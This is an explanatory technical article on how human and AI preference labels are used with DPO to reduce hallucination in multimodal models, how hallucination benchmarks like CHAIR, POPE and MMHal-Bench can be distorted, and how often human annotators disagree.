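# Human and AI preference labels for reducing hallucination in multimodal models, and the effect of label noise

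## What is a preference label, and how can it make a multimodal model hallucinate less?

A multimodal model is a language model that takes both images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to caption photographs and answer questions about them. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HII-DPO*, describe the usual design. A vision encoder turns the image into numerical vectors, a projector converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each new token depends on the image, the user's prompt and the tokens already written.

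A hallucination is a statement in a response that the image does not support. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the main types with one faulty description. The description mentions "some benches and a fence" where there are none (a wrong object). It calls the blossoms pink, which is the wrong colour (a wrong attribute). It also says of a woman in the picture that people are "standing around her, watching", when the people are there but are not doing that (a wrong relation). Papers define these types differently, so their error rates by type are rarely comparable. For example, Bai and colleagues count a cat described as a dog as a wrong object, whereas *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) counts it as a wrong attribute.

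Some authors define hallucination more broadly. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, include conflicts with world knowledge, such as mistaking the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids. Research on preference labels deals mostly with conflicts between text and image. Under this narrower definition, leaving something out is not a hallucination, though a model that mentions fewer objects has fewer chances to be wrong.

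Hallucination was widespread in the models used in most of this research. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had people check responses from GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading multimodal model, and found obvious hallucinations in 45.9% of them. One cause is the associations that models learn from text. Kitchens and sinks occur together so often in training data that a model may mention a sink because it has just written "kitchen". Yang, Guo and colleagues masked objects out of photographs and found that models of several sizes and designs still described them.

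Ordinary fine-tuning does little to correct such habits because it only trains the model to imitate good answers. Yu, Yao and colleagues argue that a model trained this way never learns what separates good answers from bad ones. A preference label provides that contrast by marking one answer as better than another.

### One pair, from image to training

A preference label marks one of two responses to the same image and prompt as the better one. For example, a model might be asked to describe a photograph of a kitchen that shows a stove and a wooden table but no sink. The model answers twice, choosing its tokens with some randomness, to produce two candidate responses. One describes a stove beside a wooden table, and the other describes a stove beside a sink.

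A labeller, who may be a person or an automatic judge, then compares both responses with the photograph and marks the table response as preferred. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), for example, splits each response into single claims, turns every claim into a yes-or-no question ("Does the clock read around 11:20?") and has a multimodal model answer it. The response with fewer rejected claims is preferred. Every method produces a preference pair, which consists of the image, the prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Training sets in this field range from about 1,400 such pairs to 80,000.

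The older way to train on these pairs has two stages. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) first trained a separate reward model to predict which response people would choose, then used reinforcement learning to train the multimodal model to produce responses with high predicted scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) for text-only models in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO trains on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model. It soon became the usual choice for reducing hallucination, and work published in 2026 still builds on it.

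### The DPO loss

Training adjusts the model so as to make a number, the loss, as small as possible. For one preference pair the DPO loss is

−log σ( β [ log( π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w) ) − log( π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l) ) ] )

Here y_w is the preferred response (w for "winning") and y_l is the rejected one (l for "losing"). π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y, given the image and the prompt. π_ref(y) is the same probability under the reference model, which is normally a frozen copy of the model from before training. σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm. β controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference model; *mDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) sets it to 0.1.

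The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice in which every response has a hidden reward and the chance that a labeller picks y_w over y_l is σ of the difference between their rewards. Rafailov and colleagues showed that when a model maximises reward while staying close to the reference, the reward for a response equals β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that is the same for every response to a given prompt. That term cancels in the difference, which leaves the expression inside σ. The loss is therefore small when the rewards implied by the model's probabilities make the observed label likely.

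For the kitchen pair, suppose the reference model gives the table response a probability of 0.010 and the sink response 0.020. (The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so real descriptions have far smaller values, but the loss depends only on probability ratios.) Before training, π equals π_ref, so both logarithms are zero and the loss for every pair is −log σ(0) = −log 0.5 = 0.693.

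Now let a small update raise the table response to 0.012 and lower the sink response to 0.016. The ratios to the reference are 1.2 and 0.8. The difference of their logarithms is 0.182 − (−0.223) = 0.405, which β reduces to 0.0405. Since σ(0.0405) is 0.510, the loss falls to 0.673. (With the label the wrong way round, the same update would have raised it to 0.714.)

The sink response is still more probable than the table response, at 0.016 against 0.012. The loss has fallen because it measures change relative to the reference model, not which response is more probable. It can fall even if the preferred response becomes less probable. If the table response fell to 0.009 and the sink response to 0.012, the ratios would be 0.9 and 0.6, their quotient would again be 1.5, and the loss would again be 0.673. Wang, Zhou and colleagues report that the probability of preferred responses often decreases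 during DPO on multimodal data, and they add a term to the loss to prevent this.

### What the model learns from a pair

The loss's only information about quality is which response is labelled "preferred", and it has no separate term for truth. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, along with whatever distinguishes the two across many pairs, be it accuracy, length or phrasing. Yu, Yao and colleagues divide the difference between two responses into behaviour that people really prefer, shallow features that correlate with the label (such as certain words), and random variation in phrasing. Only the first is worth learning. The shallow features mislead the model, and the random variation increases the number of pairs it needs to learn the same behaviour.

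Models can pick up wording from preference labels. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) counted hedges such as "appears to be" in a public set of response pairs labelled by GPT-4V. Preferred responses contained 1.48 times as many as rejected ones. After DPO on these pairs, the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B hedged 2.3 times as often as before. Some of this hedging may be appropriate caution about unclear images, but a model can also learn such phrases without making better use of the image.

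DPO may not need the image at all. Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small multimodal model, on 10,000 GPT-4V-labelled pairs, then repeated the training with every image removed. On a hallucination test scored by GPT-4, the version trained without images did about as well as the other, or slightly better. In this case, the model could learn whatever DPO taught from the text of the responses alone. This is only one small model and one test, but it suggests that a better score doesn't necessarily mean the model has become better at interpreting images.

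One remedy is to make the two responses alike in everything except their accuracy. Yu, Zhang and colleagues generate all candidates with the same model and settings, changing only the random seed, so that the two responses are similar in style. They also discard pairs until the average difference in length is below one word. When they trained LLaVA 1.5 7B with the larger LLaVA-NeXT 34B as the judge, 10.1% of the trained model's image descriptions contained a hallucinated object, compared with 25.7% without the control on how candidates are generated.

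### Ranking, correcting and corrupting

The kitchen pair is an example of ranking, in which the model produces two responses and a labeller chooses between them. Sun and colleagues collected 10,000 human labels this way. They told crowdworkers to choose the response with fewer hallucinations and to consider helpfulness only in a tie. Ranking is simple, but the chosen response may still contain errors. If one description invents a sink and the other miscounts the chairs, the labeller must still choose one. If they choose the second, DPO treats the wrong chair count the same as the rest of the response. Yu, Yao and colleagues found that annotators often could not agree on which long response was better when the responses had different faults.

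They therefore asked people to correct responses instead. The annotator rewrites only the false segments, and the corrected text becomes the preferred response and the original the rejected one. The two responses therefore differ almost only where the original was wrong. Their annotated responses averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments, of which 41.2% concerned objects and 20.3% positions. A model can also make the corrections, as GPT-4V did in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025).

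Preference pairs can also be made by adding errors to good answers. In *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) took 17,000 existing answers as the preferred responses and had GPT-4V insert plausible errors to produce the rejected ones. In one example, the original answer describes two men in a small boat, one of them watching a television. The corrupted version adds fishing poles, describes the standing man as seated and has both men watching the television. Nobody has to judge which answer is better, because the corrupted one is worse by construction. However, this depends on the quality of the original answers. They came from a dataset that a text-only version of GPT-4 wrote from captions and object positions, and Sun and colleagues note that some of its answers do not match the images. The inserted errors may also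 differ from those the model in training makes by itself, in which case its own errors go largely uncorrected.

On-policy pairs consist of responses from the model being trained, while off-policy pairs contain text from another source, such as a different model or a human editor. Yang, Luo and colleagues count a response as on-policy if the reference model gives it a probability above some small threshold. They argue that DPO can hardly learn a preferred response whose probability is far below that threshold. Suppose the reference model gives a rewritten description a probability of 10^−60. If training raised this to 10^−30 while the rejected response's probability stayed the same, the loss with β at 0.1 would already be down to about 0.001. Further training would then barely raise the description's probability, even though the model would still practically never write it.

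They interpret earlier results to mean that ranking a model's own responses works better than correction or corruption for this reason. The methods they compare also differ in data and training settings, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Corrected responses have still been useful. Yu, Yao and colleagues used 1,400 of them to cut the rate of object hallucination in their base model, Muffin, by 34.8%, as counted by human annotators. Some of that reduction may come from other changes, since they also fine-tuned the model on a human-labelled set of questions about images and stopped training on random crops, which can remove objects that the text mentions. A lightly corrected response keeps most of the model's own words, so it is probably closer to on-policy than a fresh answer from a stronger model.

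### Labels that are wrong

Label noise occurs when labels mark the worse response as the better one. The flip rate, ε, is the share of pairs labeled this way. At a flip rate of 0.1, about 1,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong; at 0.5, the labels are no better than coin tosses. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses the standard mathematical model, in which every true preference has the same probability ε of being reversed. These errors are random, much like those of an annotator who occasionally clicks the wrong response by accident.

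Systematic error follows a feature of the response, such as its length or wording. If a judge always picks the longer response, and the longer response is worse in 1,000 of 10,000 pairs, the flip rate is 0.1, the same as for the careless annotator. But all 10,000 labels, including the correct ones, train the model to prefer longer responses.

Label errors that are independent and have no common direction tend to average out as more labels are collected, but errors that persist in one direction do not. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes this argument about human raters working under stress. The paper proposes a hypothesis and does not measure raters, but the statistical argument applies equally to an automatic judge, which can repeat the same mistake across an entire dataset. The flip rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a set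 of labels will do.

Sun and colleagues paid $3,000 for their 10,000 human preferences, or 30 cents each. An AI label takes computing time or a fee to the owner of a proprietary model. A cheaper label is worth using only if the model trained on it hallucinates no more than it would if trained on the more expensive one. Agreement between AI judges and people is useful evidence of this, but the trained model itself has to be tested. Whether AI labels can replace human ones depends on which mistakes the judges make and how many of those mistakes remain after training.

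## How is a fall in hallucination measured, and what can distort the measurement?

Researchers test a trained model by having it describe images and counting the false statements, or by asking it questions about images and checking the answers. Both methods need a record of what each image shows. Some tests use annotations that people made beforehand, some have people read the finished responses, and others use an automatic judge.

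### Counting objects in descriptions

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which is still in wide use. It relies on MSCOCO, a collection of photographs in which people labelled 80 kinds of object. A program splits a caption into words, turns plurals into singulars and uses a list of synonyms to match words to the 80 kinds, so that "player" becomes "person". An object counts as hallucinated if it appears neither in the labels for that photograph nor in the captions that people wrote for it. There are two scores:

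object-level CHAIR = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

response-level CHAIR = responses with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all responses

One of the paper's examples is a photograph of a woman with a phone. A captioning model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench." The program finds three objects in the caption (person, cell phone and bench), but the photograph has no bench. Object-level CHAIR is therefore 33% (one of three mentions), and response-level CHAIR is 100%. A second model wrote only that a woman is talking on a cell phone, and scored zero on both. Across both captions, the object-level rate is 20% (one of five mentions) and the response-level rate is 50%. On CIDEr, an older measure based on similarity to human captions, the caption with the bench scored higher, at 0.87 against 0.54.

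CHAIR would count the invented sink in the kitchen example as a hallucination, but not the miscounted chairs, because it does not check number, colour or position. Its score also depends on how people labelled the photographs. The MSCOCO labels include dining tables but not coffee tables, so a program that used only the labels would count a correct mention of a coffee table as a hallucination. Rohrbach and colleagues added the human captions to reduce such errors.

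The wording of the prompt can change the measured hallucination rate. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked LLaVA, an early open multimodal model, for a "short caption" and then for a "brief description" of the same images. The average response grew from 64 to 91 words, and response-level CHAIR rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. Two of the five models they tested also swapped ranks on the object-level score. CHAIR figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if the prompts, images and length limits match. One common set-up, used in *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025), has 500 random MSCOCO images and a limit of 512 tokens per description. Another is Object HalBench, which has 300 test cases and eight different prompts, according to Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025) in *CHiP*. Object HalBench also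 compares responses with the MSCOCO annotations, but it uses a GPT model to help detect the hallucinated objects.

AMBER covers more kinds of object. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, collected 1,004 images and had people annotate every visible object, including backgrounds such as floors, which gave 337 kinds. They chose images without public annotations, since models may have trained on the annotated ones. In the generative part, the model receives the prompt "Describe this image." The test has four scores:

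- CHAIR is the object-level rate, averaged over responses. (The two phone captions would score 16.7% this way, not 20%.)
- Hal is the share of responses with at least one hallucinated object.
- Cover is object coverage, the share of annotated objects that the response mentions.
- Cog is the share of mentioned objects that come from a list of absent things the annotators expected models to imagine.

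AMBER needs no judge, but its word matching makes mistakes. It may mistake the colour "orange" for a fruit, or count the "water" in "water bottle" as a separate, hallucinated object.

### Asking questions

Li and colleagues designed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) to avoid the effects of prompt wording and caption length. It consists of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" about 500 MSCOCO photographs. Each photograph has three questions about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. In one version of the test, the absent objects are chosen at random. In the "popular" version, they are objects that are common across the dataset, and in the "adversarial" version, they are objects that often appear with those in the photograph.

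POPE's main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects for which the model answers "yes"). A model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 66.7%. Several early models scored almost exactly that. POPE doesn't test which objects a model mentions unprompted, but its answers and its captions seem to be related. Li and colleagues found that InstructBLIP answered "no" for 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions, while MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445 and mentioned five.

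AMBER also has a yes/no part, with about 14,000 questions on objects, attributes and relations. It calculates F1 for "no" answers, whereas POPE calculates it for "yes" answers. A model that answers "no" more often can therefore gain on AMBER's F1 while losing on POPE's, and its accuracy can also fall. In *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a modified form of DPO raised the AMBER F1 of Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 86.0 to 89.5, but accuracy over all questions fell from 90.0% to 85.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this kind of trade-off to the trained model giving fewer "yes" answers.

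MMHal-Bench, from Sun and colleagues, has 96 questions of eight types, all of which call for a written answer. GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 6, and anything below 3 counts as a hallucination. In the original version, GPT-4 receives the model's answer, a human reference answer and a short list of objects in the image, but not the image itself.

In MHumanEval, from Yu, Yao and colleagues, people read the responses and mark the false segments. This catches errors that checking against a list of objects would miss, but people must repeat the work for every newly trained model.

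| Test | Task | Source of the truth | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR on MSCOCO | Descriptions | Human labels and captions, 80 kinds of object | None |
| Object HalBench | Descriptions | MSCOCO annotations | A GPT model helps to detect false objects |
| AMBER, generative | Descriptions | Human annotation, 337 kinds of object | None |
| AMBER, yes/no | Yes/no questions | Human annotation | None |
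| POPE | Yes/no questions | MSCOCO labels | None |
| MMHal-Bench | Open questions | Human reference answers and object lists | GPT-4 |
| MHumanEval | Descriptions and open questions | People who check each response | None |

### When a model does the grading

Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, checked several of these tests after getting unexpected results. They compared two models on MMHal-Bench by hand and disagreed with GPT-4's verdict in 21 of 96 cases. For a question about how many people were in an image, the reference answer was only that there were four. A model answered that there were four, "a man, a woman, and two children". GPT-4 gave this 1 out of 6 and marked it as a hallucination because the reference did not mention the extra detail. GPT-4 also made the opposite mistake, giving a 4 to an answer that invented a side view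 of a backpack and reporting no hallucination.

Amirloo and colleagues therefore made a variant, MMHALBench-Vision, in which GPT-4o sees the image as well as the reference text. They found that it matched human assessment better. The choice of grader can reverse a result. After one form of DPO training, the score of LLaVA 1.6 7B fell from 2.95 to 2.83 with the text-only grader but rose from 2.75 to 3.10 with the grader that saw the image. (Part of the difference may come from the change of model from GPT-4 to GPT-4o.)

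The small number of questions adds uncertainty. Fu and colleagues report MMHal-Bench hallucination rates of 43.8% for LLaVA-1.6 trained with ordinary DPO and 39.6% with their own method, a difference of four answers. They considered GPT-4 unreliable on this test and had experts compare the two models' answers. The experts rated them equal in 63.5% of cases and preferred the new method's answers in most of the rest.

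Using the same judge to label the training pairs and grade the trained model can also distort the measurement. The judge may reward any style the model learned from the judge's labels, so the score can rise even if the model hallucinates as much as before. Changes in wording alone can raise the score, as adding hedges did in a test described later.

One result from Amirloo and colleagues fits this pattern. They trained LLaVA 1.6 7B on VLFeedback, a set of 80,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4V. On LLaVABench-in-the-Wild, a test of helpfulness that GPT models usually grade, its score rose from 81 to 91, higher than that of the 34B model without this training. On POPE, which has no judge, its score fell from 86.4 to 81.8. The labeller and grader may favour the same kinds of response, or the model may have learned to give fuller answers, since the preferred responses in VLFeedback came from a pool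 that included GPT-4V's own. A grader from another model family would be a better check, and human graders better still, although they disagree with one another.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

Tests that don't use a judge can still give wrong scores if their annotations are wrong. Amirloo and colleagues noticed that most of their models scored between 86% and 88% on POPE, however much they improved on other tests. They reviewed 100 answers that POPE counted as errors and found that in as many as 20, the official answer was wrong or disputable. Some cases depended on definitions, such as whether a truck counts as a car.

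For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) then had two people re-annotate all 500 photographs. They found that 9.3% of the official "yes" answers were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" answers. The "laptop" in one photograph was a separate mouse and keyboard, and the "broccoli" in another was parsley.

These figures could explain the plateau, since models that score in the high eighties may have little left to gain. A model that was right about every object would be marked wrong on 9.3% of the "yes" questions and 1.7% of the "no" questions, so its accuracy would be at most 94.5%. If it also disagreed with the official answer in every ambiguous case, its accuracy would be only 85.5%.

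The errors also favour models that often answer "yes". InternVL2.5-26B, which answered "yes" to 54% of the questions, ranked first of 17 models on the original labels but tenth on the corrected ones. InternVL2.5-78B, which answered "yes" to 44%, rose from twelfth to second. Preference training that teaches a model not to invent objects will probably make it answer "yes" less often, and the original labels count some of its correct "no" answers as wrong.

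As a model improves, label errors account for a larger share of its apparent errors. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that decides when to look at an image more closely. Of the answers this system gave after a single look, POPE marked 234 as wrong. With the labels from Neuhaus and Hein, 137 of these were correct, 41 concerned ambiguous cases, and 56 were real errors.

Amirloo and colleagues found CHAIR and Object HalBench "significantly noisy" and concluded that a better score depends partly on which kinds of hallucination the tests can detect.

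### Scoring better by saying less

Suppose an image contains ten annotated objects and a model describes seven of them correctly, then adds one that isn't there. Its object-level CHAIR is 12.5% and its coverage is 70%. Stopping after the first four objects would have cut its CHAIR to zero and its coverage to 40%, without any improvement in how well it recognizes objects.

Wang, Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in real responses. When they cut descriptions off at different lengths, the longer versions had higher coverage and more often contained a hallucination. Hallucinated objects also tended to appear in the middle and later parts of a description, so a model that learns to stop early avoids many of them.

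Comparisons between models can depend on coverage, the share of annotated objects that a model's descriptions mention. In AMBER's original results, 30.7% of GPT-4V's descriptions contained a hallucinated object, against 23.6% of Qwen-VL's. GPT-4V's rate was higher largely because its descriptions mentioned more objects. They covered 67.1% of the annotated objects, against 49.4% for Qwen-VL, and a smaller share of the objects they mentioned were hallucinated (4.6% against 5.5%).

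The same check helps with trained models. When Fu and colleagues applied ordinary DPO to LLaVA-1.6, the share of AMBER descriptions containing a hallucination fell from 48.6% to 38.9% while coverage stayed at 61.0%, so the improvement did not come from naming fewer real objects. Their own method reduced the share further, to 24.5%, but also lowered coverage to 57.8%. The loss of coverage may explain some of the drop from 48.6% to 24.5%, but it is probably too small to explain all of it.

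Training does not always reduce coverage, the share of known objects that a model's descriptions mention. Amirloo and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.6 7B separately on 5,000 preference pairs from each of two sets. With the human corrections from Yu, Yao and colleagues, coverage fell from 68.1% to 64.7%. With the deliberately corrupted answers from Zhou and colleagues, it rose to 71.8%. Both models improved on MMHALBench-Vision, but the one with lower coverage improved more (to 3.35, against 2.93), so that score alone would not have shown the loss of detail.

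There is no agreed way to combine coverage and the hallucination rate into one score. Rohrbach and colleagues cite research in which visually impaired people differed over whether they wanted image captions to be complete or correct. Reporting both measures at least lets readers decide for themselves. Many papers leave out coverage. Zhang and colleagues, for example, report AMBER's other three generative scores but not that one. Their best result for LLaVA 1.5 7B is a fall from 34.7% to 12.5% in the share of descriptions with a hallucination, and part of that fall may have occurred because the descriptions covered less of the image.

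### Which tests are still useful in 2026?

Most of these tests remain in use. Zhang and colleagues use Object HalBench, AMBER and MMHal-Bench with its GPT-4 grader, and *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) uses CHAIR. *SpecLook* and *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) both use POPE, and the latter adds a second set of questions based on another image collection. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains models on about 160,000 questions in POPE's format before testing them on POPE. A higher score after such training may reflect practice with the format, and is weak evidence of how the model would describe images.

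POPE is nearly saturated. Neuhaus and Hein found that many models answered more than 90% of both the "yes" and the "no" questions correctly, and that correcting the labels did little to change this. They recommend adding a test with harder questions about absent objects, such as DASH-B.

Object HalBench also has little room left to measure improvement. The best model from Fu and colleagues hallucinated in 4.9% of its responses, or about 15 of 300, so a few labelling errors could change which of two good models scores better. MMHal-Bench has more room. One model from Zhang and colleagues hallucinated in about 12% of its responses on both Object HalBench and AMBER, but GPT-4 judged that it did so in 37% of its MMHal-Bench answers, although some of those judgements are probably wrong.

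## How are human labels collected, and how often are they wrong?

Researchers usually rate an AI judge by how often it agrees with human labels, so errors in those labels make the rating less reliable. To produce the labels, some annotators choose between two responses, some rewrite the false parts of one response, and others rank several responses and explain their rankings.

### Choosing the better response

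Sun and colleagues collected their 10,000 comparisons through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each crowdworker saw an image, a conversation about it and two possible replies, both from a fine-tuned version of LLaVA. The form asked about helpfulness only if the two replies tied on hallucinations. This separated replies that contradict the image from replies that are merely less helpful. But they then trained a single reward model on both kinds of answer, which merged the two again.

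One of the worked examples in the instructions has its label reversed. Two replies describe a white cat resting on a couch. According to the explanation, the first reply misplaces the cat's paws and the second is accurate, but the label is "Response 1 has fewer hallucinations." One mistake can't establish an error rate for 10,000 labels, but it suggests that crowdworkers could make the same mistake, since the researchers presumably spent longer on this example than a crowdworker spends on a comparison.

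The reward model also introduced errors by sometimes missing hallucinations. It started as a copy of the fine-tuned LLaVA and had the same weaknesses in reading images, so Sun and colleagues gave it extra text about each image, such as five human-written captions. They also penalised long responses, since models trained this way tended to write more and hallucinate more. Training without these additions left the 7B model's MMHal-Bench score at 1.8, while training with them raised it to 2.1.

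However, the share of answers that GPT-4 counted as hallucinated did not fall. It was 67% before training and 68% after for the 7B model, and 55% and 57% for the 13B model. GPT-4's scale separates answers of equal accuracy only by how informative they are, so the higher score came mostly from fuller answers. (GPT-4 graded these answers without seeing the images, so its counts are themselves uncertain.)

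### Correcting the false parts

A choice between two responses gives one bit of information, namely which response is better. A correction also identifies the false words, supplies true ones, and implies that the annotator accepted the rest.

When DPO compares a response with its corrected version, it learns mostly from the corrected words. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The two versions are identical up to the first correction, so the terms for those shared tokens cancel exactly in the DPO loss. Later unchanged words follow slightly different text, so their terms cancel only approximately. When a model writes two separate responses, much less cancels, and the label applies to every difference in content and phrasing.

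Yu, Yao and colleagues gave the corrected words still more weight. They replaced the log-probability of a response with

(1/N) [ Σ log p(unchanged tokens) + γ Σ log p(corrected tokens) ]

where γ is 5 and N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones. The weighting mattered little. With ordinary DPO, 57.5% of the trained model's responses contained a hallucination, against 55.5% with the weighting, a difference of three responses out of 146.

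On MHumanEval, the share of responses with a hallucinated object fell from 33.6% (49 responses) to 21.9% (32 responses), a relative reduction of 34.8%. The share with any type of error fell from 74.7% to 55.5%.

In their tests of separate components, fine-tuning on human-labelled questions about images, without the corrections, left object errors at 34.3% but reduced the share with any error to 65.1%. The corrections therefore probably account for the whole fall in object errors and about half of the fall in the share with any error. A version trained with random crops made slightly fewer object errors (18.5%), so leaving out crops doesn't explain the fall in object errors.

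Yu, Yao and colleagues also trained their model on 2,200 rankings from Sun and colleagues instead of their own data, and got about the same hallucination rate as with about 200 corrections. Corrections may have had this advantage partly because they were made to the trained model's own responses. According to the survey *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025), the corrected responses came from Muffin, the model being trained, while the ranked ones came from a version of LLaVA. When Yu, Yao and colleagues applied their data and method to LLaVA instead, its hallucination rate fell by only 5.9% in relative terms, compared with 26% for Muffin.

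Annotators can also mark false passages without rewriting them. For *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2023), ten people marked passages in descriptions that the model InstructBLIP wrote for 4,000 images, four per image. They were allowed to miss a few words when a sentence contained too many segments to mark. Yu, Yao and colleagues object that such marks show what a model should avoid but not what it should have written.

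### Ranking several responses, with reasons

*MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) collected a much larger set of 120,000 pairs from about 30,000 questions. For questions about images, the responses came from four strong models of the time: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen2-VL-72B and LLaVA-OneVision-72B. More than 50 annotators worked for two months under eight experts, who checked samples and sent poor work back.

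The annotators scored each response for faithfulness to the image, helpfulness and ethics, wrote down their reasons, and then ranked the responses. When all the responses were equally bad, the annotators wrote a correct answer to serve as the preferred response. When all were equally good, they added errors to create a rejected response.

A reward model trained only on the rankings matched the human choice in 75% of test pairs. Training it to also write the annotators' reasons raised this to 79%. Having GPT-4o first expand those reasons raised it to 85%, so the best reward model from this human-labelled set also learned from AI-written text.

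Zhang, Yu and colleagues defend the expense of human labels with cases that GPT-4o handled badly. In one, GPT-4o ranked a wrong answer first for a geometry question, while the human annotator noted that the question lacked the information needed to solve it. Across 170 test pairs, GPT-4o agreed with the human ranking 74% of the time. Agreement was 95% for long answers and only 56% for short ones, which is surprising, since the paper argues that models struggle most with long responses. Both of these figures are based on just ten questions each.

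These figures measure agreement with the annotators, not accuracy. If the human labels are right 90% of the time and the judge's errors are independent of the annotators' errors, a judge that is right 80% of the time would agree with them in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of cases, and a perfect judge would agree with them in 90%.

A large set of careful labels did not reduce hallucination much here. After training on the full set, LLaVA-OneVision-7B still put a false object in 41.7% of its image descriptions, down from 44.0%, and its MMHal-Bench hallucination rate stayed at 38.5%. Yu, Yao and colleagues cut Muffin's rate on Object HalBench from 50.5% to 12.2% with 1,400 corrections and the additional fine-tuning. The two results are not directly comparable because the base models differ. The larger set also covered mathematics, safety and video, and its responses came from other models, so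 less of the training addressed the model's own false statements.

### How often do annotators disagree?

How much human labellers agree depends heavily on the question. Researchers usually report agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. For *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024), four people labelled 100 items from a yes/no test, and their agreement was 0.958.

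Agreement is lower when people look for errors in running text, and it falls further as the units they label get smaller. For *Models See Hallucinations* (2023), three graduate students checked video captions. On one of the two video collections, their agreement was 0.741 for whole paragraphs, 0.647 for sentences and 0.564 for single words. The study avoided crowdworkers because earlier studies had found low agreement among them. *HalDec-Bench* (2026) used crowdworkers but had qualified reviewers check the labels, because errors in captions by the best current models are often too subtle to notice at first glance.

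*Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures. The researchers collected 18,400 answers that five models gave to questions about images, and 1,600 answers that people had written with a deliberate mistake or that the researchers had translated from such answers. Three annotators checked each answer, in Chinese, English, French or Italian. Agreement was only 0.41 on whether a randomly chosen model answer contained any hallucination. With two possible labels, this measure equals 1 minus twice the share of annotator pairs that disagree, so about 30% of pairs disagreed.

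We can roughly estimate the error rate from the agreement score by assuming that every answer has a true label and that each annotator independently gets it wrong with probability e. Two annotators then disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), which makes the agreement score (1 − 2e)². A score of 0.41 implies that each annotator is wrong about 18% of the time. The table applies the same calculation to answers from each source.

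| Writer of the answers | Agreement | Annotator pairs that disagree | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.57 | 22% | 12% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.50 | 25% | 15% |
| InternVL3 8B | 0.49 | 26% | 15% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 8B | 0.47 | 27% | 16% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 0.43 | 29% | 17% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.30 | 35% | 23% |

The human-written answers were probably easier to agree on because the writers had instructions to make mistakes that a reader could find from the image alone. The differences between models are harder to explain. Gemma 3 was the largest of the five and produced the least disputed answers, so larger models do not necessarily make errors that are harder to agree on. An agreement rate measured on one model's text may not apply to another model's.

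Misjudging a single response does not always reverse a preference. Suppose one of two responses contains a hallucination, the other does not, and an annotator judges each separately with an 18% chance of error. The annotator reverses the preference only by misjudging both, which happens in 3% of cases. In another 30%, the annotator misjudges just one, so the two responses appear tied. Breaking ties with a coin toss makes 18% of the preference labels wrong, while discarding ties leaves about 5% of the remaining labels wrong. How a labelling scheme handles ties can therefore affect the error rate as much as how carefully annotators check the responses.

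### Errors and differences of opinion

Some disagreements are mistakes, but the calculation above counts all of them as mistakes. Mickus and colleagues found that annotators sometimes marked nothing in answers where the writer had planted an error. Since the intended error is known, many of these cases are probably oversights, though Mickus and colleagues also point out that people differ over what counts as a hallucination.

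The annotators also disagreed about how to classify errors. They most often confused invention (something absent from the image) with mischaracterisation (something present but wrongly described). If a response mentions a bus where the image shows a van, one annotator may see an invented bus and another a misdescribed van. Both agree that the response is wrong, so their disagreement needn't affect a preference label.

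Annotators also disagree about how much of the text is false. One answer in French described a black sheep grazing. All three annotators labelled it an invention, but one marked four short passages, another marked two longer ones, and the third marked the entire answer. These differences matter more for corrections, where the marked words determine what the model learns.

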